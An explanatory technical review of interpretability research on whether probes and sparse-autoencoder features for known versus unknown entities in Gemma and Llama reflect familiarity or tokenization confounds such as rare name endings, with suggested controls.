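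They also note that the decomposition explains the probe's decision, not the model's own computation. The decomposition is also harder to interpret for names, because by the middle layers the vector at the last token of "Lewandowski" may contain what the model has gathered from the whole name. A large share of the score for that token could mean that the probe uses the name's rare ending or the model's recognition of the person, which is stored at the same position.

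### Early-layer features behind toxicity and truth probes

Tracing a probe's score to features can show what the probe responds to at a position. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) did this for probes of toxicity, sentiment, reasoning and truthfulness, mainly in Gemma-2-2B. They replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but learn to reproduce what an MLP adds to the activation. They then traced the probe's score to the transcoders' features.

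The toxicity probe depended largely on keywords. Two features in the first layer accounted for most of its signal. One fires on insults about a person's intelligence or sanity, and the other on strong expletives and slurs. The researchers had chosen paired texts to separate toxic intent from keywords, but these two features already predicted the score.

For sentiment, the most informative feature was active in 87 of 100 cases and fired almost equally on positive and negative texts, so it probably detects the kind of text rather than the opinion. Another feature responds to superlatives, even inside proper names. For the reasoning probe, one feature fired on 71 reasoning prompts and no simple recall prompts. It responds to comparisons such as "formal or casual", which are part of the question's phrasing.

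The features behind the truth probe included one for place names and another for proper names in academic contexts, which Palit and colleagues call specific to the dataset. They describe the place-name feature as a detector of falsehoods such as "The Capital of France is Berlin". But the true version of that sentence also contains two place names. The feature can help only if it fires more strongly on mismatches or if place names are more common in either the true or the false statements. The second would be a confound.

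Palit and colleagues tested the traces by removing the features that contributed to the toxicity probe but not to the model's next word. The average probe score fell from 102.5 to 41.3, and the predicted word never changed. This confirms that the features as a group drive the probe's score, but not that each one has the meaning its examples suggest. Tracing also misses anything the transcoder fails to reproduce, and the analysis of which features are present ignores how strongly they activate.

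A probe can validly depend on particular words. A toxicity probe may respond to slurs because they are part of what makes a text toxic, but a rare ending is not part of what makes a person unknown. Tracing a familiarity score to fragments of a name isn't suspicious in itself, since the model can identify a person only through those fragments. It is more informative to compare names that share a fragment. Suppose a feature lowers the familiarity score of "Lewandowicz" and fires on the final token "wicz". If it fires equally on a famous surname with the same final token, perhaps that of the poet Adam Mickiewicz, it responds to the ending rather than to the person's obscurity. The researcher could then remove the feature and score all the names again. A fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.60 would mean that most of the separation had depended on that feature.

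## Sparse autoencoder features for known and unknown entities

Ferrando and colleagues picked their sparse autoencoder features for known and unknown entities from a very large pool. Many features in such a pool respond to tokens, so the search may have selected some of those by mistake, a risk that an ordinary probe doesn't have.

### Choosing one feature from hundreds of thousands

Ferrando and colleagues searched all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B, but they don't state which size of autoencoder they used. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) worked with two sizes of Gemma Scope autoencoder for this model, with about 16,000 and 65,000 features per layer. The smaller size would give Ferrando and colleagues 26 × 16,384 = 425,984 candidate features, and the larger about 1.7 million.

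In a pool this large, some features separate the classes by chance. Suppose each feature fires on a random half of all names, and the experiment has 50 names in each class. The separation score, which is one class's firing rate minus the other's, would average zero for any single feature, but the highest score among 425,984 independent features would typically be about 0.46. With 1,000 names per class, it would drop to about 0.1. A feature that separates the classes by chance also loses its advantage on new names.

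A feature that fires on rare endings keeps its advantage on new names that are tokenized the same way. Suppose a genuine familiarity feature fires on 75 percent of unknown names and 10 percent of known ones, while a rare-ending feature fires on 80 and 10 percent. Their scores, the differences between these rates, are 0.65 and 0.70, so the search picks the rare-ending feature. A probe trained on the same names would probably mix the two signals, but this search returns only one. The chosen feature would fail on names matched for tokens, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that the model has no familiarity feature. Repeating the whole search on matched names is safer than retesting only the chosen feature.

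### Features that track tokens

Token features are common because they reduce the reconstruction error that training minimizes. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35 to 45 percent of the features in a public set of autoencoders for GPT-2 small reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70 percent reconstruct common pairs of tokens. In layer 8, 76 percent of the features responded to at least one token when the model received only a start marker and that token.

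Dooms and Wilhelm attribute this partly to the training text, where some short sequences occur more than a million times as often as a typical one. An autoencoder reduces its total error most by reconstructing those frequent sequences well. The activations make this easier because, at every layer in 38,000 prompts, the activation at the last position closely resembled the one the model computes for a single token, often the prompt's own final token.

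The most common tokens tend to have their own feature, while less common tokens share one, usually with tokens of similar meaning. A shared feature could separate two lists of names even if no two invented names had the same ending. The percentages come from a small model and may not hold for Gemma Scope. They also depend on the autoencoder's size, because each feature responds to fewer tokens in larger autoencoders.

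Dooms and Wilhelm propose giving the autoencoder a lookup table with one vector for each vocabulary entry. The table adds the current token's vector to the reconstruction, so the features no longer have to supply it. In autoencoders with such a table, fewer than 5 percent of the features fired on any single token. If an unknown-entity feature also appeared in one of these autoencoders, it would be less likely to be a token feature, though it could still be one because the encoder still receives activations that contain the token.

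Gemma Scope's autoencoders contain features for spelling. Chanin and colleagues looked for features that identify a token's first letter. In layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B, they found one that fires on most tokens beginning with S, with an F1 score of 0.81, but not on "short". A feature for variants of "short" fires instead, and it also encodes the initial S. When the researchers removed the direction for an initial S from this feature, deleting the feature no longer significantly affected how well the model named the letter.

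They call this feature absorption and found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested. Training penalizes the number of active features, so one feature that covers both "short" and "begins with S" is penalized less than two separate features.

Absorption could affect known and unknown entities differently. A very famous person may well have a dedicated feature, while an obscure person is unlikely to have one. The dedicated feature could absorb the general signal for known entities, and the general known-entity feature would then not activate on some of the most famous names. These gaps would lower the separation score of a genuine known-entity feature, and the search might instead select a token feature that has no gaps.

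### Inserting trigger tokens into ordinary text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, ran worked solutions with explicit reasoning and ordinary web text through several models, and selected the 100 features in each layer whose activations differed most between the two. To test these features, they found the tokens on which each one fired most strongly and inserted a few of those tokens into the web text.

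Inserting a few tokens significantly raised the activation of 45 to 90 percent of the supposed reasoning features, depending on the model, layer and dataset. That range includes small effects, and Ma and colleagues classified each feature by its strongest result across several ways of inserting tokens, which makes a positive result more likely. In the main results, 23 to 66 percent of the features showed a large effect, defined as a shift of at least 0.8 standard deviations.

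Ma and colleagues tested 248 of the remaining features by asking another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, to write counterexamples, either texts without reasoning that activated a feature or paraphrases of reasoning that didn't. None of the 248 met their definition of a genuine reasoning feature. The definition is strict, since a feature that usually tracks reasoning could fail on a few texts written to fool it. They acknowledge that features may respond to both reasoning and wording, or that information about reasoning may be spread over many features.

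They also give a mathematical reason why an autoencoder might favour a verbal cue over the behaviour it accompanies. Their simplified model writes the activation as

h = a·v + b·g

where v is a single direction for the cue, and g is random variation spread evenly over many other directions. The code minimizes the squared reconstruction error plus λ times the sum of the absolute feature values. In this setting, it shrinks every component by λ/2 and sets any component smaller than that to zero.

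Suppose the cue has size 1 and the variation has a typical total size of 1, spread over 100 directions at about 0.1 each. If λ/2 is 0.3, the cue shrinks to 0.7. A component of the variation stays nonzero only if it is more than three standard deviations from zero, which happens about once in 370 cases. By Ma and colleagues' bound, the code keeps less than 0.3 percent of the variation's squared size on average.

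This argument would apply to familiarity if recognizing different people produced activations with little in common. If familiarity instead lies along one direction, an autoencoder can preserve it as easily as a cue for rare endings.

Ma and colleagues mention Ferrando and colleagues' features as a related case but didn't test them. Adapting the insertion test to names would need some care. Inserted into ordinary text, the token "wicz" would attach to the preceding word and form a string that was not in the model's training data, so an unknown-entity feature should fire. A fairer test would check whether the feature fires on the same token at the end of a well-known name.

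### Features selected on sixteen names

The search can also select a feature because it fits the particular names in the list. In a small experiment in *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) prompted GPT-2 small with 2,000 sentences built from 16 names, such as "When Mary and John went to the station, John gave a book to", where the right continuation is "Mary". He trained an autoencoder with 1,024 features on the activations at the last position in layer 9.

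For every name, he found a feature that fired strongly when the name was the right answer and weakly when it belonged to the other person. The ten most selective features each identified their name with an AUROC of 1.00. This was an easy test, because the negative prompts didn't contain the name.

Munigety then tried eight new names, and none of the ten selected features was the most active for any of them. A different feature was most active for Anna, Mark, Tim and Kate, another for Lucy and Emma, and a third for Peter and Paul. The autoencoder already contained these more general features, but the search had ranked them below features for individual names.

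The autoencoder was trained only on prompts with the same 16 names, so it was likely to develop features for them. Gemma Scope's developers trained theirs on much broader text, so the problem is probably milder there. All the names in both lists were also single tokens. Munigety notes that GPT-2 splits names like Beatrice and Ophelia into two or three tokens, and that his analysis suits them less well because information about each name is spread over several positions.

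The selected features weren't essential to the model either. After Munigety removed fifteen of them at once, the model still gave the right name in 98 percent of the prompts.

### How Ferrando and colleagues chose their features

Ferrando and colleagues took 7,487 basketball players, 10,895 films, 7,904 cities and 8,448 songs from Wikidata, a public database of facts. They asked Gemma 2 2B and 9B about attributes of each entity, such as a player's birthplace or a film's director. An entity counted as known if the model got at least two attributes right, and as unknown if it got all of them wrong. They discarded the other entities. Later, they repeated the study on Llama 3.1 8B.

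The unknown class therefore consists mostly of obscure real names rather than made-up ones. As in Brzezinka's comparison of famous and obscure athletes, this rules out made-up names as the cue, but the known and unknown names may still differ in how common their tokens are. Dropping the entities between the two classes probably widens that difference.

A name's spelling can also influence its label. A model that has learned nothing about a town may still predict the right country because the name looks Polish. The town counts as known only if the model also gives another correct answer, so these guesses alone probably mislabel few entities. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some labels may be wrong for this reason.

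They split the entities into training, validation and test sets and calculated the separation scores at the final token of each name. Each feature had four scores, one per entity type, and they chose the feature whose lowest score was highest. They did this separately for known and unknown entities.

Using the lowest score partly protects against a tokenization confound, because the four types probably differ in how their names split into tokens. Film and song titles often end in ordinary words whether or not they are famous, while the names of small cities are more likely to end in rare fragments. In the following constructed example, a feature for rare endings scores higher than a familiarity feature on players and cities, but its lowest score is lower.

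| Feature responds to | Players | Films | Cities | Songs | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare endings | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.75 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Familiarity | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The protection fails if some token cue separates all four types. Famous names might be shorter in every category, for example.

Ferrando and colleagues also excluded features that fired on more than 2 percent of random tokens from the Pile, to make sure the chosen features were specific to entities. This filter removes features for common tokens or general properties of text, but not features for rare fragments, which make up little of the text. A feature that responds to tens of thousands of rare vocabulary entries would pass if those entries together accounted for 1 percent of the tokens.

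The best features came from the middle of the network. In Gemma 2 2B, the separation scores rose until about layer 9 and then levelled off, and the features that worked for all four entity types were also in the middle layers. If the final token's identity were enough to separate known from unknown entities, we would expect good features in much earlier layers, where that identity is easiest to read. A cue that depends on how the model combines several tokens could still produce this pattern.

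### "Turquoise Submarine" and "20 Angry Men"

Ferrando and colleagues give five pairs of examples. In each pair, the features for known entities fire on one example and the features for unknown entities fire on the other. Some pairs fit a tokenization explanation much better than others.

| Known | Unknown | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Michael Joordan | The spelling of the surname, and so its tokens |
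| LeBron James | Wilson Brown | The whole name, but the new one consists of ordinary names |
| San Francisco | Anthon | The whole name |
| 12 Angry Men | 20 Angry Men | Only the number |
| Yellow Submarine | Turquoise Submarine | Only the first word |

The misspelled "Joordan" is a poor test, because the result would be the same whether the feature detects odd surnames or unfamiliar people. "Wilson Brown" is better evidence, since neither word is likely to break into rare fragments. The film and song titles are better still, because the two titles in each pair end in the same word, so the activation at the final token starts from the same embedding. A feature that depended only on the final token would respond identically to both titles.

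These examples make it unlikely that the feature simply responds to rare endings, at least for titles. But they are a handful that the researchers selected for display, so they can't show how often the feature fires on ordinary-looking names in general. "Turquoise" may also have more tokens than "Yellow".

Ferrando and colleagues also show how the features activate on sentences a language model wrote about well-known things, such as Twitter and the Mona Lisa, and about mostly fictional ones. These sentences help show that the features work beyond the four entity types. But the fictional names, which include Quixium, Khalindor and Vexnor, almost certainly split into unusual pieces, so the sentences do little to separate familiarity from tokenization.

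Another possible explanation, which would also cover the titles, is that the feature responds to sequences of tokens that rarely occur together, whatever the individual tokens are. "Yellow" often comes before "Submarine" in the training data, while "Turquoise" probably hardly ever does.

A simple version of this mechanism exists in GPT-2 small. *Enumerating objects a model “knows” using entity-detection features*, a forum post that builds on work on known-entity features, describes a first-layer neuron that typically activates at about 2 on known two-token names and much lower on unknown pairs. An attention head in the same layer helps produce this difference. At the second token of a known pair, the head attends strongly to the first token, while in an unknown pair it spreads its attention over about five preceding tokens.

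The post uses this mechanism to search all 2.5 billion possible token pairs. The resulting list includes "Kansas City", "Harry Potter" and "Elizabeth Warren", but also "Serge Johnson", "Serge Roberts" and "Mechanical Manning". The post estimates that at least half of the pairs are real. It suggests that the neuron responds to some incorrect names because common first names raise its activation whatever surname follows.

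The evidence is informal, since the neuron was found using fewer than five examples, and a first-layer neuron in GPT-2 may have little to do with features halfway through Gemma. But the post shows that a model can produce something like a familiarity signal by matching token pairs, before it has retrieved any facts. Matching a known pair is part of recognizing a name, so it isn't a confound in the same sense as a rare ending. The signal would mislead a researcher who took it to mean that the model can answer questions about the person. Names like "Serge Johnson" would help test this in Gemma, because they would activate a pair detector but don't belong to anyone famous.

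### Songs released after the training cutoff

Ferrando and colleagues also measured how often the chosen features fired on 283 song titles released after the models' knowledge cutoff.

| Share of titles on which it fires (%) | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown-entity feature | 53 | 55 | 76 |
| Known-entity feature | 6 | 22 | 13.4 |

In all three models, the unknown-entity feature fired much more often. Song titles mostly consist of ordinary words, so this is further evidence that the feature doesn't only detect rare fragments. However, at least 41 percent of the titles activated neither feature in Gemma 2 2B, so the features are far from complete detectors.

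The comparison would be more informative with a group of famous older songs whose titles have the same token counts and equally common endings. Without that group, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from the songs being new. Newer titles may use unusual spelling or lower-case letters more often, which would change their tokens. A new song can also share its title with an old one, which biases the comparison in the other direction. Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that some of the titles may overlap with the training text.

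### Whether predictable tokens explain the features

Ferrando and colleagues tested one alternative explanation based on tokens. The last token of a famous name is usually easy to predict from the earlier ones, so a known-entity feature might fire on predictable tokens and an unknown-entity feature on surprising ones. They ran the models on a large sample of web text and correlated each feature's activation with the probability the model had assigned to the current token.

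| Model | Known-entity feature | Unknown-entity feature |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.067 | −0.000 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.062 | 0.009 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.003 | 0.047 |

They call these correlations negligible and conclude that predictability alone can't explain the features. But a feature that rarely fires can't have a high correlation with a property that varies across all tokens. If we treat the feature as simply on or off, the correlation is

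r = (difference in average probability) × √(q(1 − q)) / s

where q is the share of tokens on which the feature fires, and s is the standard deviation of the probabilities. The difference is between tokens where the feature fires and tokens where it doesn't.

Gemma 2 2B's unknown-entity feature fires on 0.5 percent of tokens. If the token probabilities have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.4, the correlation would be just −0.07 even if the feature fired only on tokens with a probability of zero. The reported correlation of zero is therefore evidence against the hypothesis for this feature, but weaker evidence than it would be if correlations near −1 were possible.

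For the known-entity feature in the same model, the conclusion could reverse. It fires on 0.6 percent of tokens, so under the same assumptions a correlation of 0.067 would mean that those tokens have an average probability 0.35 higher than the others, which is a large difference. The calculation is rough because activations vary in strength and the spread of the probabilities may differ from what was assumed. Still, comparing the average probabilities directly would test the hypothesis better than the correlation does.

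This test also doesn't control for token count or for how rare the final token is, which are the properties that matter most for a tokenization confound. Predictability differs from rarity because a common word can be hard to predict and a rare fragment can be easy, as "wicz" probably is after the first part of "Mickiewicz".

### Effects on refusals and attention

The features affect what the model does. Ferrando and colleagues added the directions they had found in the base model to the chat version's activations, at the last token of the name and the tokens that end the user's question. On 100 questions about unknown entities, adding the unknown-entity direction raised refusals in Gemma 2 2B to almost 100 percent for every entity type. Changing the model's weights so that no layer could write along this direction made refusals much rarer. Ten random features served as controls.

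The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B, and in Llama 3.1 8B, adding the known-entity direction didn't reduce refusals. The added vectors were about twice as long as the original activation. As with any steering experiment, a direction that represented both unfamiliarity and token rarity could produce the same change.

One series of answers from a steered model could reflect either a direction for unfamiliar people or a direction for odd spelling. Ferrando and colleagues asked Gemma 2 2B where the player Leo Barnhorst was born and steered the model with increasing strength. Without steering, its answer was made up (Berlin), and at moderate strengths its answer was mostly that it had no information. At a strength of 700, above the range they used for their main results, the output was a request for the correct spelling of the name, and at higher strengths it contained the suggestion "Leo Barnhart".

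Such features may not be interchangeable, since amplifying Galeone and colleagues' feature for invented entities had no effect on refusals in the same chat model. The two groups chose different features and steered differently, and either difference could explain the discrepancy.

The effect on attention is more specific to factual knowledge. When a model answers a question about a person, certain attention heads in later layers copy facts from the name to the end of the prompt. Ferrando and colleagues found that these heads attend more to known entities than to unknown ones. In Gemma 2 2B, adding the unknown-entity direction to a known name reduced the heads' attention to that name, and adding the known-entity direction to an unknown name increased it.

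They compared each feature's average effect on attention across later heads with the effects of ten random features in each model. The known-entity feature raised attention significantly more than all ten random features in Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B, and more than seven in Llama 3.1 8B. The unknown-entity feature lowered attention significantly more than nine random features in Gemma 2 2B and all ten in Llama 3.1 8B, but only one in Gemma 2 9B. In Gemma 2 9B, the second-best unknown-entity feature beat nine.

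This pattern is expected if the features mark whether there are facts to retrieve, though a signal for rare fragments could also produce it.

Ferrando and colleagues also found a kind of feature that is less affected by the tokens in the name. They read the activations of Gemma 2B's chat version just before its answer, where every prompt has the same token, and looked for features that distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. The best had an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary web text, it activates on phrases about missing information, such as a report that the cause of a fire "remains under investigation". These phrases use common words, so rare fragments can't explain why it activates there. But the feature predicts errors rather than familiarity, and it is much less accurate at this than the best probes are at separating famous from invented names.

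### Checks that would separate the explanations

Ferrando and colleagues report no baseline based on token count or final tokens, and no feature search on names matched for either. They also don't test whether the features still fire when the same name is tokenized differently. The evidence from ordinary-word titles makes it unlikely that the features detect only rare endings, but it doesn't show how much the tokens contribute to the separation scores.

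One quick check would be to give the model each vocabulary entry alone, as Dooms and Wilhelm did, and record which ones activate the unknown-entity feature. If thousands of rare fragments activated it, individual tokens would probably account for part of its score. If almost none did, the feature would have to depend on combinations of tokens.

The existing list of players also allows a direct control for the final token, because many basketball players share a surname. Suppose the list contains 12 known and 30 unknown players called Williams, and the unknown-entity feature fires on 2 of the known and 24 of the unknown ones. The separation score for this group is 0.80 − 0.17 = 0.63, and the final token can't have contributed to it directly. Comparing the average score across all shared surnames with the score for the full list would show how much of the separation depends on the endings.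 First names could still differ in token count and in how common they are, so the researcher should also compare players matched on both.
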